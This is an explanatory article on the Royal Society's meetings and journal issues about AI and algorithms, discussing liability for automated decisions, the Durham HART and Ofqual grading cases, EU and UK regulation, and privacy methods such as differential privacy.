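# The Royal Society's scientific meetings and Philosophical Transactions issues on AI and algorithms

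## How the meetings and journal issues work, and which have covered AI

The Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences, holds scientific meetings and publishes journals. One of these, *Philosophical Transactions*, began in 1665 and is the longest-running scientific journal. It now has two series. Series A covers mathematics, the physical sciences and engineering, including computing and AI, and Series B covers biology. A team of outside researchers, called guest editors, puts together each issue on a single subject.

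Several issues of series A have covered machine learning and the decisions computers make about people. The best known on the social side is "The growing ubiquity of algorithms in society" (2018), which grew out of an October 2017 meeting in London. Its contributors asked who is responsible for a computer's decision, who may use personal data, and how to tell when an analysis has gone wrong. Other researchers addressed the same problems in later issues, through 2026.

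### From proposal to printed issue

The Society has published collections on single subjects since the 1990s. Three of its journals (the two series of *Philosophical Transactions*, and *Interface Focus*) publish only such collections, with a combined 50 to 60 issues a year, according to the Royal Society (2023). An issue starts either from a meeting or from a proposal to the journal.

Researchers propose the meetings. The Royal Society's *Scientific Meeting Call for Proposals* (2024) requires at least one organiser to be a UK national or work in the UK, but no organiser has to be a Fellow. On the form, organisers explain why the subject is timely, how far the meeting will bring out opposing views, and why the subject would make a good journal issue. They also suggest three referees, who should not have worked in the same department as them or published with them in the past five years. Twice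 a year the Hooke Committee, whose members come from across the sciences, chooses from the proposals after reading them alongside the referees' reports. It expects some speakers to be early-career researchers, no more than 60% to be of any one gender, and 80% to have firmly accepted.

If a proposal is accepted, the meeting takes place about 18 months after the proposal deadline. The papers then have to be written and reviewed, so they may well come out more than two years after someone proposed the subject. That is slow for machine learning, although organisers can ask for a fast-track meeting.

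The standard discussion meeting lasts two days at the Society's building in London, with room for up to 300 people and others online. It has at most 16 speakers, and the suggested timetable gives each about half an hour, plus 15 minutes for discussion. Theo Murphy meetings are smaller, with up to 80 people at a residential venue. Science+ meetings combine a scientific subject with a related one such as policy or economics. A discussion meeting leads to a journal issue unless the journal's editor judges the subject out of scope. The editors decide case by case whether to publish issues from fast-track, Theo Murphy and Science+ meetings. The organisers become the guest editors, every speaker has to supply a paper, and the articles are labelled "discussion meeting issue".

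The other route to an issue does not require a meeting at the Society. A team of researchers sends the journal's Editorial Board a proposal that describes the subject and names the intended authors. The Board sends it to outside reviewers and then accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. Articles published this way carry the label "theme issue", though the Society also uses the term loosely to include issues that come from meetings.

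Both routes then follow the same process. Each paper goes to one of the guest editors, who chooses the reviewers, waits for at least two reports and decides whether to accept it. Another contributor to the issue may review the paper, but at least one reviewer must not be a contributor. An invitation does not guarantee acceptance, and the Royal Society encourages guest editors to reject papers that are not good enough.

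The weakness of this process is that the people who invite a paper also choose its referees and decide whether to accept it. The outside reviewer and the earlier scrutiny of the whole proposal help, and the journal's staff watch for conflicts of interest. Even so, an issue reflects what a few editors thought worth commissioning and is not a survey of the field.

The Royal Society states its own positions in reports published under its name, such as *Data management and use* (2017), written jointly with the British Academy. Its meetings and journal issues should not be taken as Society policy. According to the Society's *Scientific and policy meetings* page, a meeting does not necessarily represent a Society position or imply endorsement of the speakers. Guest editors control the content of the journal issues.

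### The meeting of October 2017 and the issue that followed

The meeting on algorithms took place on 30 and 31 October 2017. The speakers included lawyers, computer scientists, economists, statisticians and graphic designers. Bobby Stuijfzand, a data scientist at the University of Bristol who attended, described the meeting in the Jean Golding Institute's *The Growing Ubiquity of Algorithms in Society*.

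The first day covered law, transparency and regulation, and much of the discussion was about systems whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. Stuijfzand gives the example of a self-driving car in a fatal accident. If no one can tell why the car drove as it did, a court will struggle to say who is liable. One speaker asked, "if something is not testable, can it be contestable?" A legal right to challenge a decision is of little use to someone who cannot examine how it was made.

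Day two began with uses of algorithms. UN Global Pulse, a United Nations data initiative, was developing ways to get reliable information out of disaster areas, such as finding buildings and settlements in satellite images or running speech recognition on radio broadcasts to locate events. The day's second subject was health data. Good algorithms need many records, some as sensitive as a person's genome, and researchers had repeatedly re-identified people in supposedly anonymous data. Speakers discussed several technical remedies, including differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of an analysis.

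The issue appeared in August 2018 as volume 376, issue 2128, with an introduction and twelve papers. The statisticians Sofia Olhede and Patrick Wolfe edited it. Their introduction, *The growing ubiquity of algorithms in society* (Olhede and Wolfe, 2018), sorts the papers by subject.

Half of the papers concern law, ethics and accountability. Christina Blacklaws wrote on the transparency and accountability of algorithms, and Mireille Hildebrandt on the difference between legal rules that programmers write into code and regulation by systems that learn from data. Marion Oswald asked what administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their discretion, requires of officials who rely on risk-scoring tools. Chris Reed argued for regulating AI through liability first and new legislation later. Hetan Shah wrote on checks for bias and on public trust, and Cat Drew on using service design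 methods to put ethical principles into practice in four projects.

Two papers discuss privacy. Kobbi Nissim and Alexandra Wood compared its technical definitions with its ordinary meaning, and Chloé-Agathe Azencott weighed patients' privacy against the needs of precision medicine, which fits treatment to a person's genes.

The remaining four are studies of particular uses. Martijn Schuemie, Patrick Ryan, George Hripcsak, David Madigan and Marc Suchard worked on making studies of existing health data reproducible. John Quinn, Marguerite Nyhan, Celia Navarro, Davide Coluccia, Lars Bromley and Miguel Luengo-Oroz mapped refugee settlements from satellite images. Slava Mikhaylov, Marc Esteve and Averill Campion looked at how government can work with universities and companies on AI. Marco Bastos and Dan Mercea studied bots and trolls in the campaign before the Brexit referendum.

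### What Olhede and Wolfe's introduction explains

The introduction defines an algorithm as a set of instructions to follow exactly, like a recipe. Some algorithms give the same result every time (sorting a list), and others involve chance (shuffling cards). Algorithms were not new in 2018, but the supply of data and computing power had grown. Researchers used to decide what they wanted to learn and then design an expensive experiment or survey to find out. Now data accumulate as a by-product of other activities and may not represent the population that someone wants to study. Olhede and Wolfe mention a scheme in which residents reported damaged streets by mobile phone. The reports showed where the phones were more than where the damage was, and collecting more of them would not have fixed this.

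Accurate data can also mislead, because they record an unfair society. The example in the introduction is arrest rates that differ by race.

Olhede and Wolfe then distinguish models built to explain from models built to predict. An explanatory model gives a simple rule for how the data arose, with some room for chance. The simplest example is a straight line, y = a + bx + e, where b shows how y changes with x and e is the variation the line leaves unexplained. A predictive model does not need such a rule. It only has to keep errors small on new cases, and it can be as complicated as the data will support.

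Machine learning, in which a program works out its own settings from data, belongs mostly to the second tradition. In supervised learning, the program learns from examples with known answers and classifies new ones. In unsupervised learning, it looks for groups that nobody has labelled in advance. Neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of adjustable calculations, had existed for decades, but they became competitive at recognising speech and images and at translating only from the mid-2000s, because of faster computers and larger data sets. They are the usual example of a black-box model, meaning one where people cannot easily follow how the input leads to the output.

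As an example of the trouble this can cause, Olhede and Wolfe imagine an algorithm that screens job applicants and uses the font of each CV. The font may help predict whom the employer will want, but most people would say it should not affect the decision. The problem is worse if font choice correlates with gender or ethnicity, because the algorithm would then be indirectly sorting people by those traits. With a black-box model, the employer might never find out. These problems could arise even if the algorithm predicted well. Deleting gender and ethnicity from the data would not fix the bias, because the font would still carry some of the same information, and without the deleted columns nobody could measure the bias or correct for it.

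Olhede and Wolfe give a sample explanation that describes an algorithm as a ten-layer neural network with performance assessed by mean-squared error. This could be true but would tell a rejected applicant nothing. They think the amount of explanation required should depend on the stakes. People might accept good average performance for trivial decisions but expect much more openness when someone is denied a mortgage or parole.

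The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, three months before the issue came out. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has consented to, or that national law allows, with safeguards such as human intervention. A recital in the regulation's preamble also mentions an explanation of the decision. Lawyers were already debating whether that amounts to a "right to an explanation", and the introduction leaves the question open.

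Olhede and Wolfe also complained that public debate swung between unrealistic hopes and overblown fears, and that existential worries, such as autonomous weapons running out of control, crowded out privacy and bias. They pointed to three large cases: the health service's sharing of 1.6 million patients' records, the alleged transfer of data on more than 80 million Facebook users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and the breach at the credit agency Equifax, which affected nearly 150 million customers. These cases are evidence that the nearer harms were real and big, but not of what the public was talking about, which Olhede and Wolfe describe in their introduction without measuring it. The editors' choice of papers fits their view, since none of the twelve takes catastrophic risk as its subject.

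### Other issues and meetings on AI

The Society's other issues and meetings on AI include these:

- November 2018: "Governing artificial intelligence", a theme issue (volume 376, issue 2133). Corinne Cath, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi edited it. The introduction, Cath, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, traces its eight articles to three workshops at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, so a theme issue can have meetings behind it too. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Governing artificial intelligence* (2018) assigns the issue to series B, but it appeared in series A.
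- June 2023: "Cognitive artificial intelligence", a discussion meeting issue (volume 381, issue 2251) with ten papers and an introduction by its editors, Bundy, Chater and Muggleton (2023), in *Introduction to ‘Cognitive artificial intelligence’*.
- October 2024: a discussion meeting whose programme is the Royal Society's *Beyond the symbols vs signals debate*. Marta Kwiatkowska, Peter Dayan, Tom Griffiths and Doina Precup organised it.
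- 2026: "World models in natural and artificial intelligence", a theme issue (volume 384, issue 2320). Adam Safron and Michael Levin edited it, according to Garfield, in *Continual Learning*, a podcast series that Safron co-hosts.
- 2026, by July: "Safe, secure and robust AI for safety-critical systems", a theme issue. Desmond Higham and Ajitha Rajan edited it, and Higham (2026) introduced it on the Society's blog.
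- August 2026: "Advancing uncertainty quantification in AI systems", a theme issue on how to state a model's doubt in numbers. The announcement by Davie (2026), of Royal Society Publishing, names K. Nguyen, R. Barber, V. Copley, A. Gammerman, V. Vovk and J. Ziegel as editors.
- September 2026: a Theo Murphy meeting on what animal brains can teach AI researchers, the Royal Society's *Nature of intelligence* (2026). HaDi MaBouDi, Andrew Barron and Mikko Juusola organised it.

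The Royal Society's *Artificial intelligence* page lists several more on neighbouring subjects, such as swarms of robots and secure computing hardware.

The 2023 issue and the 2024 meeting concern an old dispute in AI. One camp builds systems from symbols, meaning explicit facts and rules that a program combines step by step. The other trains neural networks on raw signals such as pixels, sounds or text. The organisers of the 2024 meeting wanted to combine the strengths of both approaches and to learn from how people reason.

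Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, sharpen the dispute because they learn from text alone yet handle language well. In the 2023 issue, Ellie Pavlick considered two objections to treating them as models of human thought: that they have no internal symbols, and that their words have no connection to the world. Bundy and colleagues report that she judged both "not proven". The networks may form something like symbols internally, and they may inherit the meaning of words from the community whose language they learned. In his abstract for the 2024 meeting, Terrence Deacon accepts the second objection, saying that the models relate words only to other words and that nothing outside the text anchors them.

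The world models issue covers a similar question more broadly. A world model is a simplified internal representation of the environment that an AI system can use to try out decisions before it acts, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* explains. In their introduction, Safron, Levin and Klimaj ask whether systems trained on huge amounts of data learn to model the world as living things do, with a sense of context, time and value, or whether their abilities come mainly from surface patterns in the data. Despite the overlap, the issue almost certainly did not come out of the 2024 meeting. Its articles are labelled "theme issue", and neither of its editors was among the meeting's four organisers.

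## Who answers for an automated decision

When a computer refuses someone a loan, or a driverless car injures a pedestrian, somebody may have to pay compensation or remake the decision. The 2018 contributors disagreed about whether existing law could settle who that should be. Chris Reed, a professor of law in London, thought it mostly could.

### Reed's case for using existing law

In *How should we regulate artificial intelligence?*, Reed (2018) argues that lawmakers should wait before writing general rules for AI. Replacing human decisions with AI will create new risks whose consequences nobody can foresee, and lawmakers who cannot tell what will go wrong are badly placed to write general rules against it. Meanwhile, existing law makes people and companies liable for harm, whatever tools they use. Reed supports new rules only where AI clearly creates a risk that current law cannot handle.

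All this also depends on the producers of AI systems being able to explain the systems' decisions, because a court can assign liability only if it can find out what happened. Reed accepts an explanation after the decision (ex post) where the main aim is to compensate victims. An explanation before anyone uses the system (ex ante) is harder to give, and requiring one could rule out some techniques, including neural networks. Reed would demand one only where a system threatens fundamental rights or where the public needs reassurance that the technology is safe.

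Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist. Under Reed's scheme, engineers examine the car's records after the accident. If the owner had ignored a warning to repair a sensor, the owner may have been negligent. If the software detected the cyclist but misjudged her speed, the manufacturer may be liable for a defective product, and under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 the cyclist would not have to prove carelessness. Nobody needs to have predicted the accident. But the public does need reassurance before such cars are allowed on the road, so Reed could ask for an explanation in advance at that stage.

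The 1987 Act gives producers a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time would not have let them discover the defect. If the risks of AI are as unforeseeable as Reed says, producers will use that defence and some victims will go uncompensated. For cars, Parliament closed much of this gap in July 2018 with the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act. When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Reed favours this kind of legislation, which makes a narrow fix to one known problem.

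Olhede and Wolfe raised a different objection in their introduction. In a large data set many attributes behave alike, so it can be hard to find the one that decided a case. A lender's model might use postcode, income and years at the same address, which tend to go together. An investigator who removes the postcode may find that the score barely changes, because the other two carry the same information. The same can happen with each of the others, so every input can seem to have had little effect. The editors thought that this sort of analysis might need technical standards. They also asked when a designer is negligent. Someone has to choose between the best average performance and limiting the damage in the worst cases, because a system usually can't do both.

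In the November 2018 issue, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll replied to worries of this kind in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll 2018), which denies that any software is wholly beyond understanding. People build a system for a purpose and decide that it is fit for use. Outsiders can examine its design and goals, or its inputs, outputs and results, without following every internal step. When they can't, it is often because whoever runs the system has the power to keep them out. Kroll's argument is useful to a court deciding whether the lender tested its model properly, but less useful to an applicant who wants to know why she was refused.

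In *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, Winfield and Jirotka (2018) proposed fitting robots with an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, that would continuously store sensor readings and internal state. They expected, but did not guarantee, that it would make the causes of accidents much easier to find. They also wanted an equivalent of Britain's air accident investigators for driverless cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for such inspectors.

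### Public officials and the Durham police tool

Reed's scheme works best when money can put things right. But officials can also act unlawfully without owing anyone damages, for instance by refusing to consider a person's circumstances. Marion Oswald, a lawyer then at the University of Winchester, examined decisions that officials make using an algorithm's prediction in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector* (2018). Oswald argues that English administrative law can govern these decisions because judges have long used it to control officials' discretion.

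Oswald's main British example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART, which Durham Constabulary used to sort arrested people into high, medium and low risk of reoffending. It helped custody officers decide who could join Checkpoint, a programme that dealt with problems such as addiction and kept people out of court. HART was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each vote on the answer. The police were open about the method and the input data, but the model had more than 4.2 million decision points, and publishing all of them would not have told an arrested person much.

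Oswald adapts three legal rules to such tools, one of which concerns giving reasons. English courts have never imposed a general duty to give reasons, but when officials do have to give them, the reasons must be intelligible and leave no substantial doubt about whether the decision was lawful. Using an algorithm doesn't lower that standard, though the detail needed depends on the setting. A police officer at a violent home has no time to consider a model's margins of error, but the officer's managers should know them. A parole board has the time and should know much more.

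Officials must also ignore irrelevant considerations, but lawyers and statisticians mean different things by "relevant". The criminologist Richard Berk wrote that if shoe size helps to predict reoffending, it can go into the model, and it doesn't matter why it helps. A lawyer would want shoe size to have some link to the purpose of the decision. A program can score well on accuracy while relying on irrelevant factors. Oswald describes an experiment by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin with two programs that classified documents as being about Christianity or atheism. People who saw only the accuracy figures tended to choose the worse program, which relied on stray words such as "Posting". Explanations of individual predictions let them spot the mistake.

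The third rule is that officials must not hand over their discretion or restrict in advance how they will use it. Against this, the psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl had argued that when a formula and a committee disagree on the same facts, one can't use both and should go with whichever is more accurate. Oswald accepts this when the facts are the same, but they rarely are. HART used only data from the force's local systems, not from neighbouring forces or the Police National Computer, while an officer might know about a suspect's mental health, family or victim. The question may differ too. An officer deciding whether to detain someone after charge must ask whether there are reasonable grounds to think detention necessary, and a forecast of reoffending covers only part of that question.

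HART's results were modest. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports on a preliminary study of people taken into custody in 2016 and 2017 and followed for two years. The tool was right 53.8% of the time and custody officers 52.2%. It did better on the people it rated low risk, where it was right in 78.8% of cases against the officers' 66.5%. In *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, the campaign group Fair Trials calls the overall figure no better than flipping a coin. That is unfair, since random guessing among three categories would be right about a third of the time. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, cited the HART research in *Information Law and Automated Governance* (Sales, 2023) as support for the idea that algorithms can be far more accurate than people, but an overall gain of 1.6 percentage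 points is weak support for "far".

Fair Trials has a stronger case about the inputs. HART used commercial postcode profiles with labels such as "Asian Heritage" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope". A 2017 study of the tool had already warned of a feedback loop, in which police pay more attention to high-risk areas, make more arrests there and feed those arrests into the next version. Oswald had thought judges might accept demographic inputs if their link to the tool's purpose was explainable and unbiased. No court decided whether these qualified. According to Thompson, Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources it took to keep refining the model to meet legal and ethical requirements (Fair Trials dates the end to 2021). By the time its use ended, the tool had assessed about 12,200 people.

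Later scholars have been less confident than Oswald that the old rules are enough. Williams (2021), in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, thinks administrative law can govern algorithmic decisions only if it becomes more nuanced, for example about errors that a system repeats on a large scale. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, finds that the rule against delegation has become so permissive since the 1940s that it will be poorly suited to algorithms. Butler's finding matters most for Oswald's third rule, which depends on courts being willing to rule that an official has delegated too much.

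### Rules written as code and rules learned from data

Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, examines what happens when computers apply the law in *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* (2018), and distinguishes code-driven from data-driven regulation. In the code-driven kind, programmers translate a rule into instructions of the form "if this, then that", as in a benefits system that stops payments when recorded savings pass a limit. In the data-driven kind, a program learns patterns from examples, such as past judgments, and uses them to predict how a court would decide a new case.

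Anyone who can read the benefits code can compare it with the statute and show any mistake the programmer made. The learned system may have no written rule to compare. It has also learned from past decisions, and a lawyer in a new case may want to argue that those decisions were wrong. Hildebrandt therefore asks whether such systems count as law or only as regulation, a way of steering behaviour. Her remedy is "agonistic machine learning", which would oblige developers, lawyers and the people affected to build adversarial questioning into the system's design. The proposal is attractive, but Hildebrandt says little about who would pay for it.

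Oswald also discusses Hildebrandt's warning that explaining a decision is different from justifying it. A judge could explain a ruling by what she had for breakfast, but that would not make the ruling lawful. Oswald replies that explanations still expose errors that a court can then correct.

The EU's top court has since dealt with a version of this problem in two cases about credit scores. In *SCHUFA Holding*, decided in December 2023, a bank refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank and the agency could each have said the other was responsible. The ruling supports Oswald's worry that whoever supplies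 the prediction can end up making the real decision.

The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, and that a complex formula was not enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. The ruling largely settles the argument about a "right to an explanation" that Olhede and Wolfe had left open, and it supports Reed's belief that explaining a decision afterwards is feasible, at least for credit scores. It does not fully answer the editors' objection about correlated inputs. A higher income and a different postcode might each have changed the score, and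 the customer would still not know whether the model was using one as a stand-in for the other.

### Checking who is harmed

Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, doubted that transparency would achieve much. According to Olhede and Wolfe's summary of his paper, *Algorithmic accountability* (2018), apparent transparency does not solve every problem, and it is better to look for differential impact, meaning that a system treats some groups worse than others. A regulator can check this by comparing results across groups, without understanding how the model works internally. *Research summary* (Khan, 2020) lists Shah's other proposals, including piloting a model on several data sets and giving people a right to challenge unfair decisions. Shah also wanted every regulator, including those with no responsibility for data, to prepare for these systems.

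Christina Blacklaws, who became president of the Law Society of England and Wales in 2018, put more weight on transparency. In her short paper, *Algorithms: transparency and accountability*, she examines the GDPR's protections, considers whether the legal system can adapt quickly enough and calls for continuing public debate. She later chaired a Law Society commission that in 2019 recommended a national register of algorithms used in criminal justice.

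England got a test of both views in August 2020. The pandemic had cancelled school exams, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to award A-levels, the grades that decide university places. For each school and subject, the model set the share of pupils who would get each grade as

P = C + r(q − p)

Here C is the share of the school's recent pupils who got that grade. The model used earlier exam results to predict what share of the 2020 pupils would get it (q) and what share of the previous pupils should have got it (p). The fraction of pupils with earlier results on record is r. If 10% of past pupils got an A, q was 15%, p was 12% and every pupil had a record, then 13% would get an A in 2020. Teachers ranked their pupils, and the ranking decided who got which grade.

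The model was not a black box, since Ofqual published the formula and a long technical report on results day, 13 August. Yet a brilliant pupil at a school with poor past results had little chance of a top grade, whatever she had done herself. The model lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers in England had proposed. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which tended to be generous. Private schools have more of these classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools. After four days of protest, the government dropped the model and let pupils have their teachers' grades.

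Shah was right that publication alone would not make the system acceptable, although it did help critics see the problem quickly. The case gives less support to his own remedy, checks for differential impact. Ofqual had compared results across groups, including by sex and ethnicity, and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias, but such checks find only the differences that someone thinks to look for. The case best supports Kroll's argument, because the model was easy to understand and the trouble came from its purpose, which was to stop grades rising nationally. Article 22 gave pupils little help, because Ofqual maintained that the decisions were not fully automated, since teachers and exam board staff took part.

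In the same week, the Court of Appeal gave Shah's approach some legal force. *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* concerned cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. The judges held that the police had broken their equality duty, partly because they had never properly checked whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. The ruling did not depend on proof that it was. The duty dates from 2010 and is not specific to AI, so the ruling also supports Reed and Oswald, who had said that old law could apply to new tools. Oswald had specifically named this duty.

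### Ethics codes or binding law

Paul Nemitz, a senior official at the European Commission, disagrees with the policy of waiting. In *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence*, from the November 2018 issue, he argues that a few companies have too much power for voluntary ethics to restrain them. These companies have the money, run the platforms on which people debate politics, hold the personal data and lead AI research. Governments had already tried leaving the internet largely alone, and Nemitz thinks it went badly. He wants parliaments to pass enforceable laws on anything that touches fundamental rights. He rejects the complaint that technology changes too fast for this, because lawmakers can write rules that do not depend on a particular technology, as they did with the GDPR.

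In the same issue, the philosopher Luciano Floridi gave ethics a smaller role. His paper, *Soft ethics, the governance of the digital and the General Data Protection Regulation*, uses "hard ethics" for the moral arguments that shape new law, and "soft ethics" for what an organisation ought to do beyond complying with existing law. A company might, for example, decide against using customers' data in a way the law allows. Floridi admits that this works only where the law is already decent, so soft ethics depends on much of the legislation that Nemitz wants.

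In Winfield and Jirotka's account, ethical principles lead to technical standards, some of which regulators then make compulsory. They counted ten sets of principles for robots and AI, seven of them from 2017 alone, and found little evidence that anyone was putting them into practice. So they proposed five "pillars" for organisations. An organisation should publish a code of conduct and protect staff who report problems, train everyone in ethics, assess the ethical risks of each new product, be open about how it does all this, and really value ethics. They concede that the last is hard to prove.

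The EU sided with Nemitz. Its AI Act of 2024 bans some uses and sets duties for "high-risk" ones such as credit scoring and many police tools. These systems must keep automatic logs, much as Winfield and Jirotka had wanted, and people affected by certain decisions get a right to an explanation. But the Act's history gives Reed some support. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models like those behind chatbots, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations. The bans took effect in February 2025, and most of the high-risk duties were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. One reason was that the EU had regulated before the technical standards were ready, whereas Winfield and Jirotka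 had put standards first.

The EU ended up closer to Reed on liability. A directive proposed in 2022 would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The EU has still updated its ordinary law on defective products, and the new rules cover products sold from 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and let a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. This helps when the deciding factor is hidden, because the victim no longer has to find it. But the rules mainly cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so a person wrongly refused a loan gets no compensation under them.

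The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's rules on automated decisions. It replaces Article 22's general restriction on fully automated decisions with permission to make them in most cases, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. People must still be told about a significant automated decision and be able to contest it and get a human to intervene. Shah's right of challenge survives, but the GDPR protection that Blacklaws examined is weaker. The Act also defines a decision as automated if no human had "meaningful involvement", so merely approving the computer's answer should not count as involvement. Courts will have to decide how much involvement is enough. They may hear many cases, because 70% of government bodies in a 2024 survey cited by Sales (2025) were piloting or planning to use AI. In late 2026 Britain still had no general AI act, so most of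 those cases will be decided under data protection, equality and administrative law, as Reed and Oswald recommended.

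## Who may use personal data, and what protects it

Data protection laws such as the GDPR cover only personal data, meaning information about someone who can be identified. If a hospital makes its records anonymous, it can share them much more freely, but people can often still be identified from records that look anonymous.

In *Is privacy privacy?* (2018), the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim and the legal scholar Alexandra Wood say they think part of the trouble is that the legal and technical ideas of privacy developed separately. They trace the legal idea to social norms. An 1890 American essay defended a "right to be let alone" against newspaper photographers, and many countries copied the principles that a 1973 US government report set out for handling records about identifiable people. Meanwhile, statisticians and computer scientists were inventing ways to publish data safely. Their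 definitions of privacy are precise and rigid, while the law's are flexible and vague, and the two sets of definitions differ on what needs protecting and what counts as a breach.

An organisation can obey the law and still expose people. The American health privacy rule, HIPAA, lets hospitals publish records once they delete 18 kinds of identifier, although the remaining details may still identify a patient. A law can also set a standard that is impossible to meet. The US Census Bureau must not publish anything that allows an individual to be identified. Read very strictly, this would stop it from publishing any statistics, since every statistic reveals a little about the people behind it.

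### Why removing names fails

In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney obtained hospital records from Massachusetts that left out patients' names but included their birth dates, sex and ZIP codes. The public voter roll listed the same three details along with names. Sweeney matched the two and found the medical records of the state's governor, William Weld. Azencott (2018), in *Machine learning and genomics*, cites an estimate that these three details uniquely identify 87% of Americans.

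The next step is to blur the details until every record looks the same as at least k − 1 others, a rule called k-anonymity. Azencott gives an example with three patients in their twenties whose ZIP codes begin with 47. If the hospital releases only "47***" and "2*" for each, nobody can tell which record belongs to whom. But if all three have cancer, anyone who knows that a friend is among them learns the friend's diagnosis. Later versions of the rule require a mix of diagnoses in each group. They still depend on guessing what an attacker already knows, and with data as detailed as a genome they work only if the hospital deletes most of it. Nissim and Wood object that this approach fixes one weakness at a time and gives no measure of how much protection anyone has.

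### Differential privacy

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius described a disclosure as any case where published statistics let someone learn more about a person than they could have without the statistics. Preventing all such disclosures is impossible. If you know that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, you learn her height when someone publishes that average, even though she was never in the data.

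Differential privacy, which Nissim, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, asks for less. It compares what an analysis would produce with and without one person's record. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in that record, let M be an analysis that includes some randomness, and let S be any set of possible results. The analysis is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of databases and every S,

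Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a woman's insurer will raise her premium if she stays out of a study. With ε = 0.1, the multiplier e^0.1 is about 1.105, so taking part can raise that chance to at most about 1.105%. This limit holds whatever else the insurer knows about her, a guarantee no earlier method could give.

Analysts usually achieve this by adding random noise. For example, when a hospital publishes the number of patients with a disease, one person can change the count by at most 1. The hospital adds a random error x, whose likelihood is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Changing the true count by 1 then changes the likelihood of any published answer by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. With ε = 0.1, the average size of the error is 10 patients, which hardly matters in a count of 20,000 but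 makes a count of 5 useless.

Privacy losses also add up. Ten analyses at ε = 0.1 give a total loss of up to 1, which could raise the woman's 1% to 2.7%. Whoever holds the data therefore has to set a limit on the total, called a privacy-loss budget, and stop answering questions when it runs out.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Nissim and Wood imagine a study which finds that 60-year-old women who drink wine regularly are more likely to have kidney disease. Gertrude is 60 and drinks wine regularly. Anyone who knows this can use the study to make a better guess about her kidneys, whether or not she took part. Under differential privacy, this does not count as a privacy loss, because a method that hid such findings would make medical research pointless. Gertrude may still pay more for insurance as a result, and some privacy laws can be read as protecting her from that.

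In *Between Privacy and Utility*, Seeman and Susser (2024) describe a harder hypothetical case of the same gap. A hospital tells patients with a rare genetic disease that researchers will study their data without revealing who is ill. A life insurer combines the published results with data on consumer spending, identifies people who probably have the disease and raises their rates. The company that ran the privacy system replies that the system worked as intended, because the insurer could have made similar guesses without the study. The patients reasonably feel cheated, because they understood the hospital to be promising that their disease would stay private, while the system only limited what their taking part in the study could reveal.

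Seeman and Susser value the method as "harm reduction" but worry about who sets ε. Researchers notice immediately when noise spoils their results, but patients can't see a small rise in risk, so most of the pressure is for a larger ε. In the 2020 US census, for example, the Census Bureau settled on an ε of 17.14 for the population figures used to draw voting districts, which makes the multiplier about 28 million. With a multiplier that large, the inequality alone rules out almost nothing, although real attacks may reveal much less than the theoretical limit allows. Many census users still complained that the noise was too great for small places.

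Van Daalen, Jacquemin and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *A critique of current approaches to privacy in machine learning*. They argue that treating privacy as a mathematical problem suits the organisations that hold data, because they can meet a technical threshold and ignore what the resulting model is for. They would define privacy by harm to people instead of by leaks. They are right that a model can leak nothing and still help an insurer discriminate. But they also claim that patients are extremely unlikely to be re-identified from medical data because there is no public database to match it with, and Governor Weld's records are a counterexample. Harm is also hard to foresee when an organisation releases data, so considering it works better alongside the technical test than in place of it.

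Nissim and Wood prefer to combine the two accounts. The American law on student records describes the kind of outsider it guards against, and they and their colleagues turned that description into a mathematical model. Where the law was ambiguous, they assumed the stricter reading. They then showed that differential privacy meets the requirement. Most laws don't describe an attacker, so the same approach can't be applied to them directly. In 2020 Nissim and Aloni Cohen did something similar for "singling out", a concept in the GDPR, and found that differential privacy prevents it while k-anonymity does not. The work is slow because each legal concept has to be modelled separately, but it produces claims that a regulator can check.

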